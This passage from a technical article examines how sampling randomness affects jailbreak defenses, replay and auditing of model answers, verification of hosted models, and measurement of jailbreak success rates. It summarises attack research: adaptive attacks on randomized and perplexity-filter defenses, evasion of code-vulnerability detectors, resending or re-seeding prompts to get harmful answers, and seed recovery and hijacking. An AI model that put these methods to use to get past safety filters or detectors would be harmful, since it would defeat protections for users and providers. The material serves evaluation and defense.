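Chen and colleagues think the random defenses are far less robust than the measured 62 to 88%, so they reject the conclusion that randomness turned defenses that always fail into ones that usually work. Each measurement gives only an upper bound on robustness, because an attack may fail to find a suffix that would work. For the deterministic defenses that bound is close to zero, so the true figure can't be much lower.

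They base this on the suffix's length. With 20 added tokens, an attacker can change what a request means, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. A safety detector might then reasonably label the request safe. Since such suffixes exist, if a detector still appears more than 60% robust, the noise must have disrupted the search for them.

The example works better for detectors than for jailbreaks, because a suffix that asks for a refusal may change a detector's verdict but won't produce harmful instructions. Some of the measured robustness may also be real, since Robey and colleagues found that random changes break many GCG suffixes. Nobody has produced the missing suffixes, so the true robustness could lie anywhere between zero and the measured value. The proofs don't narrow this range much, because the certificates for short requests cover only about two changed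 tokens.

The measurements in every row are also limited because they rely on a keyword judge and don't show what happens when the attacker sends the same prompt again. If every prompt had a 68% chance of being refused on each attempt, only 15% of prompts would be refused five times in a row.

Another experiment by Chen and colleagues shows that a poor test can overstate the strength of a deterministic defense just as much. They attacked Llama 3 8B, protected by the filter for improbable text, with several versions of their method. The version designed against the whole system succeeded on 88.0% of requests within 100 steps and on 99.3% in a longer run. A version that ignored the filter during its search succeeded on only 8.0%, and one that split the text into tokens differently from the real system succeeded on 9.3%. The same filter could appear 92% robust or less than 1% robust, depending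 on the test. With a deterministic defense, though, a tester who finds the mistake can correct it and see the result at once.

Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, also tested smoothing, but on language models that flag security flaws in program code. The attacker edits the code without fixing the flaw, so that the detector classifies it as harmless. One type of attack replaces a name in the program with an optimized string. Sun and colleagues adapted SmoothLLM by making five copies of the code, randomly changing up to two names in each, and taking a majority vote.

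| Detector | Attack success without smoothing | With smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 34.6% |
| CodeAstra | 85.4% | 82.7% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 16.3% | 14.6% |

The reductions range from 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. The paper does not describe adapting the attack to the smoothing, so an attacker who did so might do even better.

Voting theory predicts this modest effect if the random changes usually miss the attacker's string. Suppose a function contains ten names and each copy changes two of them. Each copy then has a 20% chance of losing the string, and the chance that at least three of the five copies lose it is under 6%. Changing more names would help, but it would also remove information that the detector uses. SmoothLLM had much better results against chat jailbreaks, where the suffix made up more than half of the average prompt and the random changes damaged it in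 every copy.

Temperature made little difference to these attacks either. On GPT-4o, varying it changed the success rate by 1.8 percentage points. Sun and colleagues conclude that the detectors' errors are structural, meaning that the edited code leads the model to the wrong answer and sampling again seldom corrects it.

### Making attacks more expensive

Supporters of randomness can reply that a defense can be useful without stopping every attack, because real attackers have limited time, money and information. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the deterministic defenses: near-zero robustness against an attacker with full access does not make a defense useless, because practical attackers usually know less.

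The attacker's costs also made randomness valuable in Pinot and colleagues' theorem. In the two-configuration game, suppose the attacker values a harmful answer at $100 and each attempt costs c. Attacking a known fixed configuration is profitable if c is below $100. Attacking a random choice is profitable only if c is below $50, because half the attempts fail. If an attempt costs $70, the random defense therefore deters an attacker whom the fixed one would not. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion for attackers who pursue their own goals rather than maximum damage. At equilibrium in its model, the defender randomizes the threshold for raising an alarm.

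Sending a prompt to a chatbot usually costs a fraction of a cent, so this kind of deterrence rarely applies to ordinary jailbreaks. It matters more when a failed attempt has consequences, such as losing an account that is hard to replace or triggering an alert that exposes a hidden instruction.

Randomness can also increase the number of runs needed to develop an attack. In the earlier example, the attacker needs about 390 runs to judge each change to a prompt, so a search of 500 steps would take roughly 195,000 runs. The operator of a hosted service would notice that much traffic more easily than 500 requests, although the cost might not stop the attacker. Lucas and colleagues advise against random defenses when attackers have full access, but they accept that randomness makes systems more robust to attackers who can only send queries and observe the results.

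Randomness adds work mostly for attackers who still need to refine a prompt. Someone who already has a prompt that works half the time needs two attempts on average. Attackers also need to develop a prompt only once, and can then reuse or share it. An attacker who can run the same model and defense privately avoids the provider's monitoring and pays only for computing.

Randomness also makes the provider's own tests take more work, but the provider can fix the random choices during a test or examine every configuration separately, while outsiders see only one draw at a time. In the two-configuration game, testing A and B separately would show that each has a prompt that breaks it. A provider that tested only the random mixture might see attacks succeed 50% of the time and conclude that the defense stops the other half.

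Limiting what attackers can see and run makes attacks harder, even without randomness. When Sun and colleagues optimized a replacement name directly on Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, which took about 20 hours on one high-end chip, the attack succeeded on 92.6% of the flaws that the detector had caught. A string optimized on a smaller model from the same family succeeded on only 26.9%. The protection was much weaker against an attacker who could try several kinds of edit, since at least one of five kinds succeeded on 99.4% of the flaws without access to the target's weights.

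## Replaying and auditing a model's answers

After a model gives a harmful answer, its provider may want to reproduce the answer, check that a fix works or compare two versions of the model. Customers may want proof that the provider ran the model they paid for. Greedy decoding is neither necessary nor sufficient for these purposes.

### What a log already shows

A complete log contains the full prompt, the answer, the time, the user, the model version and the decoding settings, so investigators can see what happened without running the model. If they still have the weights, they can run the recorded text through the model and read the probability of each token, which shows whether the answer was typical or a rare draw. To find out how often the prompt works, they need to sample new answers rather than reproduce the old one.

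Replay is needed when someone doubts the log or the system that produced it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. The fault kept the system from choosing the most probable tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A log would record such an answer without explaining it. If a trusted system recomputes the answer from the same inputs and gets different tokens, the fault is probably in the serving software, not the model.

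For an AI agent, the log must also include everything the agent received from outside, such as web pages and tool results. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) proposes recording these inputs and supplying them again during the replay. This checks only that the agent's behavior is consistent with the record, so the replay would still succeed if someone had falsified a recorded web page.

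### Why temperature 0 is not enough

Answers at temperature 0 can vary because rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it first gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and the same happens when it adds the second 4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

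A language model's scores come from long sums, which a chip splits among many processing units. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, rejects a common explanation that answers vary because these units finish in an unpredictable order. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip, the results were identical to the last bit.

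The company instead blames the changing size of the batch, the group of users' requests that a server processes together. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a sum of four numbers, a + b + c + d. If a request is alone, the chip has spare capacity, so one unit adds a and b while another adds c and d. With four requests in the batch, each unit handles whole requests and adds the four numbers in order. Because of rounding, the two methods can give slightly different sums for the same request. The amount of other users' text affects how the chip divides the work, although the text itself never enters the calculation.

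Such differences change a greedy answer only when two tokens are nearly tied, as in Joshi and colleagues' example of 0.500 against 0.499. In practice, the gap can be wider. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) traced one change to the 280th token of an answer, where a logit of 24.625 became 24.5 and another token took the lead. These values are adjacent in the 16-bit number format they used, so this was the smallest possible change. With only two candidate tokens, a logit gap of that size gives probabilities of 53% and 47%.

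In that test the request was alone in its batch, so batch size can't explain the change. Qi and colleagues attributed the change to a standard routine for computing attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the earlier ones. When they turned the routine off, the answers became identical. Thinking Machines Lab's finding that the same batch always gives the same result therefore holds only on some software and hardware.

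Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The 1,000 runs produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

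*LLM-42* reports a similar pattern on Llama 3.1 8B. Two runs of the same request often agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference they usually diverged almost at once, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Most of these differences are harmless changes in wording, but some change what an agent does. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call an outside function, and the call changed with the batch in two of them.

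### Fixing the order of additions

Thinking Machines Lab's solution is batch-invariant computation, which adds the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. In attention, for example, it always divides 1,000 terms into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software would use the number of blocks that keeps the chip busiest. With batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

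The fixed order slows the model down because the chip can't adapt to its load. On a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention routine.

vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for serving models, soon adopted the method. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced SGLang's version within weeks and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility. The table compares measurements of what batch-invariant computation costs.

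| Source | What it tested | Cost compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Modified vLLM, Qwen3 8B | 62% more time |
| LMSYS, September 2025 | SGLang, Qwen3 8B | 34% more time on average |
| *LLM-42*, January 2026 | SGLang, Llama 3.1 8B | 24–36% fewer tokens per second |
| Zhao and colleagues, August 2026 | Large models, including DeepSeek-V3 | Up to 74% fewer tokens per second |
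| Qi and colleagues, November 2026 | vLLM, Qwen3 8B and 14B | 118–150% more time |

The figures are not directly comparable, because the models, chips and loads differed. For instance, Qi and colleagues processed only four requests at a time, and Thinking Machines Lab had found that its method loses the most speed in very small batches. Still, nothing in the 2026 measurements suggests that the slowdown has become negligible.

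vLLM's batch-invariant mode was still in beta in November 2026, according to the *Batch Invariance* page of its documentation. The mode runs on Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and the page lists several dozen models that developers have tested with it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that is off by default.

These deterministic modes do not yet give identical results for every model. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared the full lists of scores that programs computed for the same text under different conditions. The tests varied the batch, split long prompts into pieces, reused stored results from earlier prompts, and compared scores computed while generating an answer with scores computed from the finished answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four deterministic setups matched in all 784 comparisons, and the fourth, a version of SGLang, matched in about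 half. On Gemma 3 4B, the four setups matched in only 27 to 57% of comparisons.

The test was strict because it counted a difference in the last bit of one score as a mismatch, even if the chosen token stayed the same. Gemma 3 is also not on vLLM's list of tested models. Still, a provider that needs exact replay evidently has to test its own model and settings, because turning on deterministic mode may not be enough. Qin and colleagues built a system with a computer-checked proof that these conditions don't affect the scores. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons on seven models, and it generated answers faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's.

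Other researchers reduce the slowdown by applying deterministic methods only to requests that need repeatable answers. In one of *LLM-42*'s tests, only one of a server's 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, but SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all of them, and total output fell from 931 tokens per second to 415. *LLM-42* generates tokens the fast, nondeterministic way, then rechecks them in groups of a fixed size and redoes any that differ. It reached 911 tokens per second. Qi and colleagues keep the dimensions of the calculation constant for the request that needs a repeatable answer, which added only 5 to 7% to vLLM's average running time.

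Selective protection suits planned work such as regression tests, where engineers know in advance which answers they will need again. It is less useful for investigating incidents, because nobody knows beforehand which request will cause one. If the original answer came from the ordinary fast mode, a later deterministic run will give a repeatable answer, but it may differ from the original. In Qi and colleagues' experiments with ordinary batching, running the same request twice, each time batched with different requests, gave the same greedy answer only 53% of the time.

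Even with full protection, Zhao and colleagues promise identical answers only on the same type of hardware, with the same software and number format, and with the model split among chips in the same way. A provider that wants to replay an incident from last year must therefore keep the old weights, the old software and some of the old machines.

### Replaying a sampled answer

None of these methods requires greedy decoding, because once the arithmetic is stable, a fixed seed makes sampling repeatable too. A common way to sample shows how. For each token, the software draws a random number u between 0 and 1, converts it into noise g = −ln(−ln u), and chooses the token with the highest total

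s + T × g

where s is the token's score and T the temperature. This method, known as the Gumbel-max trick, chooses each token with exactly the probability that the softmax formula gives. At T = 0 the noise disappears and the rule becomes greedy decoding. The table applies it to three of the invented scores from the first example, at T = 1.

| First token | Score | Random number u | Noise | Total |
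|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 4 | 0.30 | −0.19 | 3.81 |
| Sorry | 3 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 3.37 |
| Sure | 2 | 0.90 | 2.25 | 4.25 |

Greedy decoding would choose "I", but this draw gives "Sure". Anyone with the seed can generate the same three random numbers and get "Sure" again. Rounding could still change the result if two totals were nearly tied, so sampling needs stable arithmetic as much as greedy decoding does.

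Each request also needs its own source of random numbers. If a server draws them from one shared stream, a request gets different numbers whenever its place in the batch changes. Zhao and colleagues therefore give each request its own generator. SGLang computes the noise from the seed with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input. vLLM's documentation shows seeded sampling at a temperature of 0.7.

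Storing a seed for each request costs little, since a 128-bit seed takes up 16 bytes, far less than the text of the prompt.

Stored seeds also help engineers compare two versions of a model. Suppose an update lowers q, the probability of a harmful answer to some prompt, from 12% to 10%. In the two-outcome model, if both versions use the same seeds, their results differ for only 2% of the seeds, and every difference is a harmful answer that became harmless. With separate seeds, the results would differ in about 20% of pairs, in both directions, and the improvement would be much harder to see. A single replay of the original incident is weak evidence of improvement, because even an unrelated update can change one draw from compliance to refusal.

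### Three designs compared

A provider with stable arithmetic can make its answers replayable in at least three ways. It can decode greedily. It can sample with a fresh secret seed for each request and log the seed. Or it can compute the seed from the prompt and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same seed but outsiders can't work it out. The table assumes that the model and its settings stay the same.

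| | Greedy decoding | Fresh seed, logged | Seed from prompt and key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the same prompt again | Gains nothing | Gives a new draw | Gains nothing |
| Editing the prompt slightly | Helps only if the edit puts compliance ahead | Gives a new draw | Gives a new draw |
| A prompt that has worked once | Keeps working | Works in a share q of later tries | Keeps working until the key changes |
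| What the provider needs for replay | The prompt | The prompt and the stored seed | The prompt and the key |

The defender can replay answers under all three designs, so replay is no reason to prefer greedy decoding. The designs differ in how much they help an attacker who resends a prompt.

If a prompt leaves refusal ahead by 2 at T = 1, q is 12%. With greedy decoding, the model refuses it every time. With fresh seeds, an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 92% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. With the keyed seed, 20 identical requests succeed or fail together, so the chance stays at 12%.

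Against an attacker willing to make small edits to the prompt, the keyed design combines the new draws of sampling with the repeatability of greedy decoding. Adding a space or changing a comma barely affects the model's scores but produces an entirely different seed. Twenty such versions again have a 92% chance of at least one success, and a successful version will keep working for anyone who copies it. Under greedy decoding, an edit succeeds only if it makes compliance score higher than refusal.

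A provider can limit the damage by including the user's account when it calculates the seed. A prompt that worked on one account then gets a new draw on the next, where it works with probability q. Engineers can still replay the answer if the log records the account. However, someone with ten accounts gets ten draws for each wording, and can keep using a successful prompt on the account where it worked. Only a fresh seed for each request removes reuse altogether when q is below 1, but it works by giving the attacker a new draw every time.

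Letting users choose the seed is worse than any of these designs. For a prompt with q = 1%, an attacker who tries 100 seeds has a 63% chance of finding one that works, and could then publish the prompt and seed together. Both vLLM and SGLang accept a seed with each request, so a company that builds a public service on them should not let untrusted users set it.

In its deterministic mode, SGLang uses the seed 42 unless a request sets another. A service that keeps this default gives the same answer each time it receives the same prompt, even at a nonzero temperature, and attackers know the seed. If the model is open, they can search for successful wordings on their own machines before sending any requests to the service.

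### What a known seed gives away

If a provider chooses every seed independently, a leaked seed doesn't help anyone predict the next one. The risk is greater when seeds follow a pattern, such as a counter or the time of day, because an outsider who learns one seed can guess others. In the keyed design, a leaked key exposes all past and future seeds. With an open model, the attacker could then calculate in advance which wordings will get a favorable draw, and so turn a prompt with q = 1% on average into versions that work on the first try.

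An attacker can recover a short seed from a model's answers. *Steganography Without Modification* (2026) recovered 32-bit seeds from generated text in 84.5% of 750 samples when the prompt was known. A 32-bit seed has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to check them all. Testing every 128-bit seed is impossible, so a provider can prevent this kind of search by using seeds of that length, as long as the generator uses all the bits.

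A known seed can also endanger users' privacy. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) studied image generators with only 100,000 possible seeds and found the right seed for every image, which made it easier to reconstruct the user's prompt. It would be sensible to protect stored seeds as carefully as prompts.

An attacker who controls the random number generator is more dangerous than one who only knows the seed. In *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) tampered with the random numbers a model received and could make it produce tokens they chose without changing its scores. An audit could catch this tampering, because rerunning the model with an untampered generator and the logged seed would produce different tokens. As a defense, they propose a hardware source of randomness. This source has no seed, so a provider that wanted to replay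 answers would have to store the random numbers or use the hardware only to choose seeds.

### Checking which model a provider ran

A company that hosts open models can save money by running a compressed copy of the advertised model, and the answers may look much the same to customers. A customer with the same weights and seed could regenerate an answer and compare the two, but small differences in arithmetic would cause many false alarms. If each token matched with an independent probability of 98%, only 0.2% of 300-token answers would match completely.

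Karvonen and colleagues avoid this by checking each token separately. The verifier runs the recorded prompt and answer through a trusted copy of the model and adds the noise from the shared seed to each possible token's score. At each position, it then compares the highest-scoring token with the recorded one. Each check uses the recorded text before that position, so a mismatch doesn't affect later checks. Checking is also several times faster than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once.

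When the recorded token isn't the verifier's choice, its score is the gap between the two totals. In the example with "I", "Sorry" and "Sure", a provider that reported "I" would score 4.25 − 3.81 = 0.44. Rounding errors rarely cause a large gap, while a wrong seed or a compressed model often does, so the verifier averages the scores over many tokens.

In tests on three open models, more than 98% of tokens matched between an honest provider and the verifier. On the hardest of the three, Qwen3 30B, the method scored 300-token samples from a 4-bit copy higher than honest samples more than 99.9% of the time. Smaller deviations took thousands of tokens to detect. When the honest samples came from several kinds of hardware, the method's standard version could not reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on this model. That change has little effect on a single attempt, raising q from 11.9% to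 14.0% when refusal is ahead by 2.

The shared seed makes cheating much harder. Without it, a verifier can check only whether an answer is about as probable as the model's answers usually are. Karvonen and colleagues defeated such a check by adjusting the temperature of a compressed model until the average looked right, which reduced detection almost to chance. This did not fool the check that uses the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies a similar method to detect someone smuggling a model's weights out through its answers. It calculates how much variation rounding causes in an honest run once the seed is fixed, which makes other differences easier to detect.

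Someone must fix the seed before the model writes the answer. Otherwise a dishonest provider could generate several answers and report the seed of the one it liked best. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to let customers choose the seed, but attackers could then search for a favorable one. A provider could instead publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a long secret seed before answering, and later reveal the seed to an auditor, who could confirm that it matches the fingerprint.

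Greedy decoding needs no seed, so it is convenient for spot checks. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts at temperature 0 to each of five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B. The results for Groq and Silicon Flow were consistent with the number formats the companies advertised. Those for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older template for arranging the conversation, which probably explains much of their difference. The results did not prove that any of the three ran a worse model.

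A provider that expects auditors to use greedy decoding can pass their checks by running the full model only for requests at temperature 0 and a cheaper one for everything else. Such an audit examines answers that most users never get. To audit ordinary sampled traffic, the auditor therefore needs the seeds used in sampling.

Outsiders can't use any of these methods on a closed model because they don't have the weights. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), the provider publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of its model and stores about one kilobyte of data for each token. An auditor sends requests that look like an ordinary user's, then demands proof that the answers came from that model. The provider can supply this proof without revealing the weights.

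Such proofs take a lot of computation. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one earlier system needed about 13 minutes to prove a single step of a model with 13 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by having the provider commit to the whole calculation and then prove only a few parts of it. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the calculation is divided into 163 parts and the provider proves five, three of them selected at random. If only one of the parts open to random selection is wrong, a single audit has a 1.9% chance of checking it, and it would take about 160 independent audits to reach a 95% chance. A provider that compressed the whole model would be much easier to catch, because nearly every part would be wrong.

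## What safety tests miss when they use one greedy answer

Researchers who test how well language models resist attacks usually collect one greedy answer to each prompt. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, call this the dominant setup. It takes less work because testers generate and judge only one answer per prompt, and others can repeat the result if the model's arithmetic is the same on every run. It also measures the right behavior for a service that decodes greedily. But most chatbots sample, and a greedy test can't detect harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time.

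Suppose a model refuses a prompt under greedy decoding but has a probability q of 10% of giving a harmful answer at T = 1. A greedy test scores the prompt as safe, however often the tester repeats it. With eight sampled answers, the tester would see at least one harmful answer 57% of the time. Greedy tests can also overstate the danger. If the greedy answer is harmful but q is only 40%, the test records an attack success rate of 100%.

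A repeatable result can still be imprecise. In an example by Beyer and colleagues, an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts. The true success rate on prompts of that kind could then be anywhere from 42% to 58%, at 95% confidence. Repeating the greedy test gives exactly 50% again without narrowing this range. Sampling several answers to each prompt sometimes does narrow it. With r answers to each of n randomly chosen prompts, the variance of the measured average is

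[variance of q between prompts + (average of q(1 − q)) / r] / n

Sampling one answer per prompt gives the same variance as a greedy test with the same average success rate. If an attack has a 50% chance of succeeding on each of the 150 prompts, sampling ten answers per prompt cuts the standard error from 4.1 percentage points to 1.3. If the attack always succeeds on half the prompts and never on the other half, extra answers don't reduce the standard error, and the tester needs more prompts.

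### Prompts that fail only sometimes

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi and colleagues sort attack prompts by comparing the greedy answer with k sampled ones. A prompt is "robustly safe" if all of these answers are harmless, and a "deterministic failure" if the greedy answer is harmful. It is a "concealed risk" if the greedy answer is harmless but at least one sampled answer is harmful, and a test that uses only the greedy answer misses these prompts.

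The number of prompts that count as robustly safe depends on k, the number of answers drawn per prompt. A prompt with a 1% chance of a harmful answer on each draw (q = 1%) has a 92% chance of producing none in eight draws, but only a 5% chance of producing none in 300. Without a top-p or top-k cut-off, almost every prompt has some tiny chance of a harmful answer, so "robustly safe" means only that none appeared in k draws.

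In *The Instability of Safety*, 20 answers at four temperatures included at least one harmful, compliant answer for 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt (13%). For these 454, the median expected number of queries an attacker would need was two. That median includes prompts that a model nearly always answered, and it leaves out rare failures, since 20 answers are too few to reliably detect a failure rate of one in a thousand.

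Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, searched more systematically on three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.8 27B. They used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set. For each prompt, they made the model start with each of its 100 most probable first tokens in turn and sampled 100 continuations. Among the prompts for which the most probable first token never led to a harmful answer, 34 to 68%, depending on the model, had another first token that led to harmful answers at least half the time.

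Ordinary users would see these answers much less often, because the researchers forced each opening instead of sampling it. The probability of a harmful answer, q, is the sum over all first tokens of each token's probability times the share of its continuations that are harmful. An opening with a probability of 0.01% and an 80% harmful share adds only 0.008 percentage points to q. An attacker with 10,000 tries would still have a 55% chance of getting at least one harmful answer through this opening.

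### Eight attempts against one

Joshi and colleagues argue that greedy tests create an "illusion of robustness" that grows as models become more capable. Their main evidence is a table that compares greedy decoding with eight sampled answers per prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate is 6% under greedy decoding and 32% within eight samples. They conclude that a greedy test misses 81% of this model's risk.

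These numbers are probably not measurements. The paper describes tests on prompts from several standard collections, but the table's caption uses the phrase "in our simulations" when introducing the pattern, and another table's caption refers to "simulated values". The safety section doesn't give the number of prompts. Its figures are also hard to reconcile. According to one caption, many models reach 10 to 30% with 16 or 32 samples, but in the table six of the seven models are above 30% with only eight. The table is best read as an illustration of how large such a gap could be.

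Even as an illustration, it compares one greedy answer with the worst of eight sampled ones. To find out whether sampling makes an answer more dangerous, a tester has to compare one greedy answer with one sampled answer. The table has no column for that, but its figures limit what the column could contain. The average q is lowest if every prompt has the same q, and highest if each prompt has q = 0 or q = 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest possible average is

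1 − (1 − 0.32)^(1/8) = 4.7%

and the highest is 32%. The last column below gives this range for every model.

| Model | One greedy answer | Within eight samples | Possible range for one sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 15.9–75% |
| Vicuna 7B | 52% | 70% | 14.0–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 30% | 55% | 9.5–55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19% | 45% | 7.2–45% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 13% | 40% | 6.2–40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 32% | 4.7–32% |
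| DeepSeek-R1 Distill | 3% | 28% | 4.0–28% |

For six of the seven models, the greedy rate falls within the range, so a single sampled answer could be safer or more dangerous than the greedy one. DeepSeek-R1 Distill is the only model for which a sampled answer must be more dangerous. Some of the paper's charts also confusingly label the risk from one sampled answer as "greedy".

It is also fair to compare eight attempts with each method, but this measures the success of an attacker who only resends the same text. Eight identical greedy requests would still succeed on 6% of prompts, compared with 32% for eight samples, so the table's gap does apply to that attacker.

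Real measurements support the general warning. For example, the wider search by Lin and colleagues found harmful answers to many attack prompts that had seemed safe under greedy decoding. This doesn't show that one sampled answer is more dangerous than one greedy answer, and the direct comparison described earlier found no significant difference between the two.

### Mixed reports of single and repeated attempts

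In a position paper, Beyer and colleagues criticize the field for comparing attacks that test one improved prompt once, with greedy decoding, to attacks that have many answers judged and stop at the first success. The second kind has more chances to succeed, and judge errors add to its advantage. Beyer and colleagues want papers to report the two kinds of result separately, and to compare attacks that either use the same resources or reach the same success rate.

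They also recommend checking at least about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defense. When they compared two widely used judges on 5.3 million answers, they found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. Other test details can have effects of a similar size. GCG's success rate against Llama 3.1 8B, counted over many trials, ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable setups that included a system prompt, and fell to 47% without one. Such details could easily explain a gap of a few points between one paper's greedy result and another's sampled result.

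Testers should choose the number of attempts based on the harm they care about. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* treats an interaction as unsafe if any of the sampled answers is harmful, because it evaluates what a model can produce. This rule fits tests for an attacker who can sample many answers and keep the most harmful one. For a user who sends a prompt once, the average q is the relevant number, and counting any harmful answer among many would overstate the risk.

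### How many harmless answers a claim needs

If a tester samples n independent answers to a prompt and all are harmless, the highest q that remains plausible at 95% confidence is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n once n is large. The last column of the table shows how well an attacker would do if q were that high.

| Harmless answers in a row | Highest plausible q | Chance of a harmful answer in 100 tries |
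|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 8 | 31.2% | over 99.9% |
| 32 | 8.9% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

If a tester samples 300 answers and none is harmful, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a harmful answer is below about 1% per draw. To show with the same confidence that an attacker with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of getting a harmful answer, the tester needs about 5,800 harmless answers in a row. Repeats of a greedy answer don't count towards this total because they are not independent draws.

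The calculation also assumes a perfect judge. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful answers, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers after 300 harmless verdicts rises to about 1.2%.

Testing 300 different prompts once each supports a weaker conclusion than testing one prompt 300 times. It puts an upper bound on the average chance of a harmful answer for prompts of that kind, but some individual prompts could still produce one every time. If one prompt in 200 always produced a harmful answer and the rest never did, a test of 300 random prompts would find no harmful answers 22% of the time.

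*The Instability of Safety* recommends far fewer samples: one answer under greedy decoding, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the verdict on one answer matched the majority verdict on five 98.7% of the time under greedy decoding and 90.3% of the time at T = 1. But these figures measure how well a test identifies the model's usual behavior. A prompt with q = 10% usually gets a refusal, so classifying it as refused counts as correct, even though three samples would miss its harmful answers 73% of the time.

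Joshi and colleagues are also optimistic in suggesting that 32 samples can estimate q precisely. The inequality they cite guarantees only that the estimate will be within 24 percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence.

Drawing more answers doesn't test attacks that the tester didn't try. Willison (2026), discussing a test in which 6,000 prompt-injection attempts had failed, warned that this gives no guarantee against a more sophisticated approach. If the attempts were independent and of similar quality, the formula would put the success rate of further attempts like them below 0.05%, but that limit wouldn't apply to a better attack.

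### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A company can't sample thousands of answers to every prompt its users might send, so researchers have tried to extrapolate from smaller tests. A greedy test is a poor basis for this because, if every answer is harmless, the tester can't tell which prompts came close to failing.

One kind of forecast predicts what happens when an attacker makes more attempts at the same requests. If an attack has succeeded on a share s of requests after n attempts each, Feng and colleagues predict that its success rate after N attempts will be

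1 − (1 − s) × (n / N)^α

where α comes from fitting the spread of q across requests. With s = 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%. The formula can also run in reverse to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs. In three tests that used 200 attempts per request, the researchers predicted that attacks would need 466, 382 and 197 attempts to reach a 95% success rate. The true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average forecasting error from 1.7 to 2.9 percentage points, so the method doesn't need an especially large test set.

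A service with many users faces a different problem, since it receives far more prompts than its developer tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a forecast for this case. They estimate q for every test prompt, then look at how quickly the highest values rise as the number of prompts grows. Let Q(n) be the value of q that only one prompt in n exceeds. For large n, they assume that

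−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−c)

and use the ten highest values in the test to estimate C and c. Each tenfold increase in n therefore multiplies −ln Q(n) by the same factor. In the invented example below, a test of 1,000 prompts provides the first two rows and the formula provides the rest.

| One prompt in | −ln Q(n) | Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
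| 100,000 | 2.05 | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.36 | 25.6% |

A service's risk depends on all the prompts it receives, not only the worst one. If q is the chance that a prompt produces a harmful answer, and the service answers each prompt once, its chance of giving at least one harmful answer is 1 minus the product of (1 − q) over all the prompts. Jones and colleagues found that this chance could be high even when no single prompt had a high q.

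They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest q among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, as were 72% across all test sizes. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the test prompts. Underestimates matter most because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

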